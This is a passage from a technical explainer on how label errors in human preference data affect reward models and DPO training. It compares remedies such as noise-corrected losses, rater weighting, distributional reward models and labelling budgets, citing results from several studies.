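Most experiments on faulty labels use artificial errors, because nobody knows for certain which of a real rater's labels are wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method: swap the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs, picked at random. The paper says this represents noisy, subjective or contradictory labels. Random swaps imitate wrong clicks reasonably well but subjective labels poorly, because a rater with unusual taste disagrees about particular kinds of responses rather than random pairs.

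*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early systematic study of label errors, now mostly of historical interest. The researchers treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated labels with error rates from 5% to 50%, and used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train a much smaller model on them. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they had started from. Each additional ten percentage points of label errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at an error rate of 45% and did harm at 50%.

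Gao and colleagues also compared three types of error, one that was equally likely on every label and two that were more common on close pairs. All three did similar harm, and the researchers conclude that the error rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion doesn't extend to a preference for length, because none of the error types favoured any feature of the responses.

Newer studies find similar tolerance of random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench when researchers randomised 25% of its training labels, 0.757 at 50% and 0.532 at 100%. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so randomising 50% of the labels reverses only about a quarter of them. The paper also reports robustness to "systematic shift", by which it means miscalibrated ratings, not a bias towards some feature. For *Revisiting scaling laws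 for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free ones. The scaling trend they had found with perfect labels persisted, though they suspect that it takes more comparisons to show clearly.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on Anthropic's data after reversing some labels, either at random or selectively so that shorter responses tended to win. Dr.DPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs it estimates to be mislabelled, did worse than ordinary DPO when length-dependent reversals reached 20%. Perhaps the consistent errors were easy to learn, so the correct labels looked like mistakes.

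Cho and colleagues' method was more robust. It shifts the model slightly in a direction that weakens its preferences, and gives less weight to the pairs whose preference weakens most. But its advantage depended on the errors in the labels. When they reversed 20% of labels at random in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, their method scored 27.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and Dr.DPO scored 27.44, a difference smaller than the variation between their training runs. Their method had scored 35.7 with the original labels, so the random errors still lowered its score by almost 8 points.

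*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence from real data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs produced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. If the unchecked pairs had contained only random errors, adding 12 million of them would probably have helped. They may have contained systematic errors, or they may have repeated what the starting set already covered.

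### Correcting for errors during training

*PORT* (2026) groups the remedies for DPO into label smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Label smoothing replaces certainty that the chosen response is better with a high probability, such as 0.9. With a target of 0.9, training stops pushing the two responses' scores apart at a gap of 2.2, whereas a single unsmoothed label would push them apart without limit. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes targets of 0.999 for the most trusted labels and 0.5 for trusted ties.

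Smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't undo the effect of wrong clicks. In the earlier example, wrong clicks reduced a gap of 1.39 to 0.75, and smoothing by 0.2 would reduce it further, to 0.44.

A noise-corrected loss does undo the effect, if the developer knows the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as given}) - e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}$$

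Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model finds a label surprising. With $e$ at 0.2, each label counts 1.33 times as given and minus 0.33 times in reverse. Averaged over many labels, this turns the observed 68% back into

$$\frac{p'-e}{1-2e} = \frac{0.68-0.2}{0.6} = 0.8$$

A wrong guess about the error rate can do damage. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the correction gives 95% instead of 80%. If they assume 32%, it gives 100% and the gap grows without limit. The guide says that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates error rates of 3.58% for the first dataset in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, 38.97% for Anthropic's data, and 47.77% for SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. These estimates come from flagging suspicious pairs, and some of the flagged labels may record unpopular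 opinions rather than errors.

The correction also assumes that errors don't systematically favour one kind of response. In the example where 40% of raters choose by length, the labels favour the better response only 42% of the time. A developer who mistakes this for random error and corrects for a 20% error rate will lower the figure to 37%, so the labels will favour the worse response even more.

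*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label is reversed, rather than assuming a constant error rate. It assumes that people's undisturbed choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that errors come mostly from outside causes, such as distraction. A consistent preference for longer responses would also fit that model, so a developer can't expect the method to identify it as an error without further evidence.

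Protecting against label errors can also make training worse when the labels are good. In one experiment in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), models learned to turn health workers' instructions about whom to prioritise into reward functions, which are formulas for scoring outcomes. With clean labels, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr.DPO won 40.0% and the paper's own robust method won 35.3%. At a noise level of 0.3, the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr.DPO 54.8% and the paper's method 63.9%. A developer therefore needs some idea of how faulty the labels are before choosing a robust loss.

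*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, to try to avoid relying on a single guess. It did better than the other methods its developers tried when they reversed 5% to 30% of the labels, but those reversals were random.

### Weighting raters and dropping contested pairs

If errors come mainly from some raters, a developer can give those raters less weight. Most methods for doing this assume, as the Dawid–Skene method does, that each pair has one right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

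*RE-PO* produced much lower reliability estimates for some of MultiPref's raters even when its starting estimates were 95% or 99%. This suggests that the differences between raters are real, but not that the raters with low estimates were careless.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weighted raters by how strongly their choices correlated with everyone else's. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging robot movements, this usually gave more accurate labels than a majority vote, especially when some raters were much better than others. The method assumes that raters err independently and that most of them share a goal. It can also identify a minority that consistently wants something else, so the developer can examine those labels before discounting them.

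Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for ordinary users, who can't be expected to repeat items or answer test questions. Each user compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model. The chance of choosing the stronger model's response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer that response and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. This is the formula for wrong clicks again, with $\eta$ in place of $1-2e$.

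Suppose engineers or language experts find, from a few dozen comparisons, that the stronger model should win 70% of the time. A user who picks it 70% of the time then counts as fully attentive, and one who picks it half the time counts as choosing at random. The method needs many labels from each user. With only 20 labels each, a developer who keeps users who pick the stronger model at least 12 times will keep a quarter of those choosing at random and reject 11% of the attentive users. The basic version also assumes that the stronger model should win equally often for everyone, so a careful user whose questions suit the weaker model will look careless.

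A developer could instead drop the pairs on which raters disagree. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed over half the data. It didn't help when every label was equally likely to be wrong. However, they measured the differences with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

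Dropping contested pairs can also strengthen a systematic error. In the example where 40% of raters go by length, 42% of raters choose the better response when it is shorter, and 82% choose it when it is longer. A developer who requires 70% agreement will drop every pair in which the better response is shorter and keep every pair in which it is longer. The majority always prefers the longer response in the remaining data, so the reward model cannot learn from it that a shorter response can be better.

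### Predicting a distribution

Instead of removing disagreement, a reward model can try to predict it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

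where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. A developer can then penalise responses with a wide range, for example by judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range. In the jailbreak test, this lowered the rate at which one version preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

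Simple choices between two responses give limited information about how widely their scores are spread. If A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, raters choose A 76% of the time. Doubling the difference and both standard deviations gives the same 76%. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response helps separate the two cases, because the wider distributions should produce more "much better" labels for both A and B.

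In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used this information by training their model on ties and on slight and significant preferences. They also allowed for raters' scores of two similar responses to rise and fall together. They then used AUROC to measure how well the model could tell pairs with strongly diverging preferences from pairs on which raters agreed. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so random guessing would give 0.5.

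| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy on individual labels | AUROC for divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.664 | 0.615 |

The new model improved AUROC by 0.16 over the Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels, with the same accuracy. The ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement, so a small difference between the scores they give two responses isn't a usable sign of it. The new model's AUROC of 0.615 is modest, and a developer who used the model to remove divisive pairs would also remove many that raters agreed on. A wide range of scores, like a single score, can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

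### Repeating pairs or covering new ones

A developer with money for a fixed number of labels has to decide whether to spend them on more pairs or on more labels for each pair. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) used a budget of 12,000 labels, which could cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. If 20% of single labels are wrong at random, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. The earlier rule about how many extra labels errors require gives a rough value for each plan, in error-free labels:

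| Errors in single labels | 12,000 pairs labelled once | 4,000 pairs, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,320 | 2,510 |
| 40% | 480 | 350 |

Labelling new pairs is better in both cases, provided the reward model can combine what it learns from similar pairs. New pairs are also easy to get, because a chatbot writes the responses. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once when examples are easy to get and the workers' quality is above a threshold.

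The advantage of labelling new pairs over repeating labels shrinks as errors become more common, and in practice it can disappear, because a large model may memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that repeating labels became more important as the errors increased. Repeats are also more useful if the developer keeps all three labels, because a majority vote loses the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 split. Test sets need repeats too, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake.

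*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a compromise for labelling images. The developer labels everything once, then repeatedly buys another label for whichever item is most uncertain. This suits images with one right answer, but it could waste much of the budget on preferences, because a pair that divides raters evenly stays uncertain however many labels it gets. The developer should therefore limit the number of labels for each pair.

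If single labels contain a systematic error, the developer may do better to buy fewer, more careful labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared weak labels from a small language model, priced at 10 cents each, with high-quality labels at $1 each. In one experiment, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Between those budgets, it was best to buy both and train the model on the weak labels first. These amounts depend on the task and on how weak the weak labels are. For preference labels, a developer could run the same comparison between quick labels and labels from raters who checked the facts, then test the resulting reward models on pairs where the better response is shorter.
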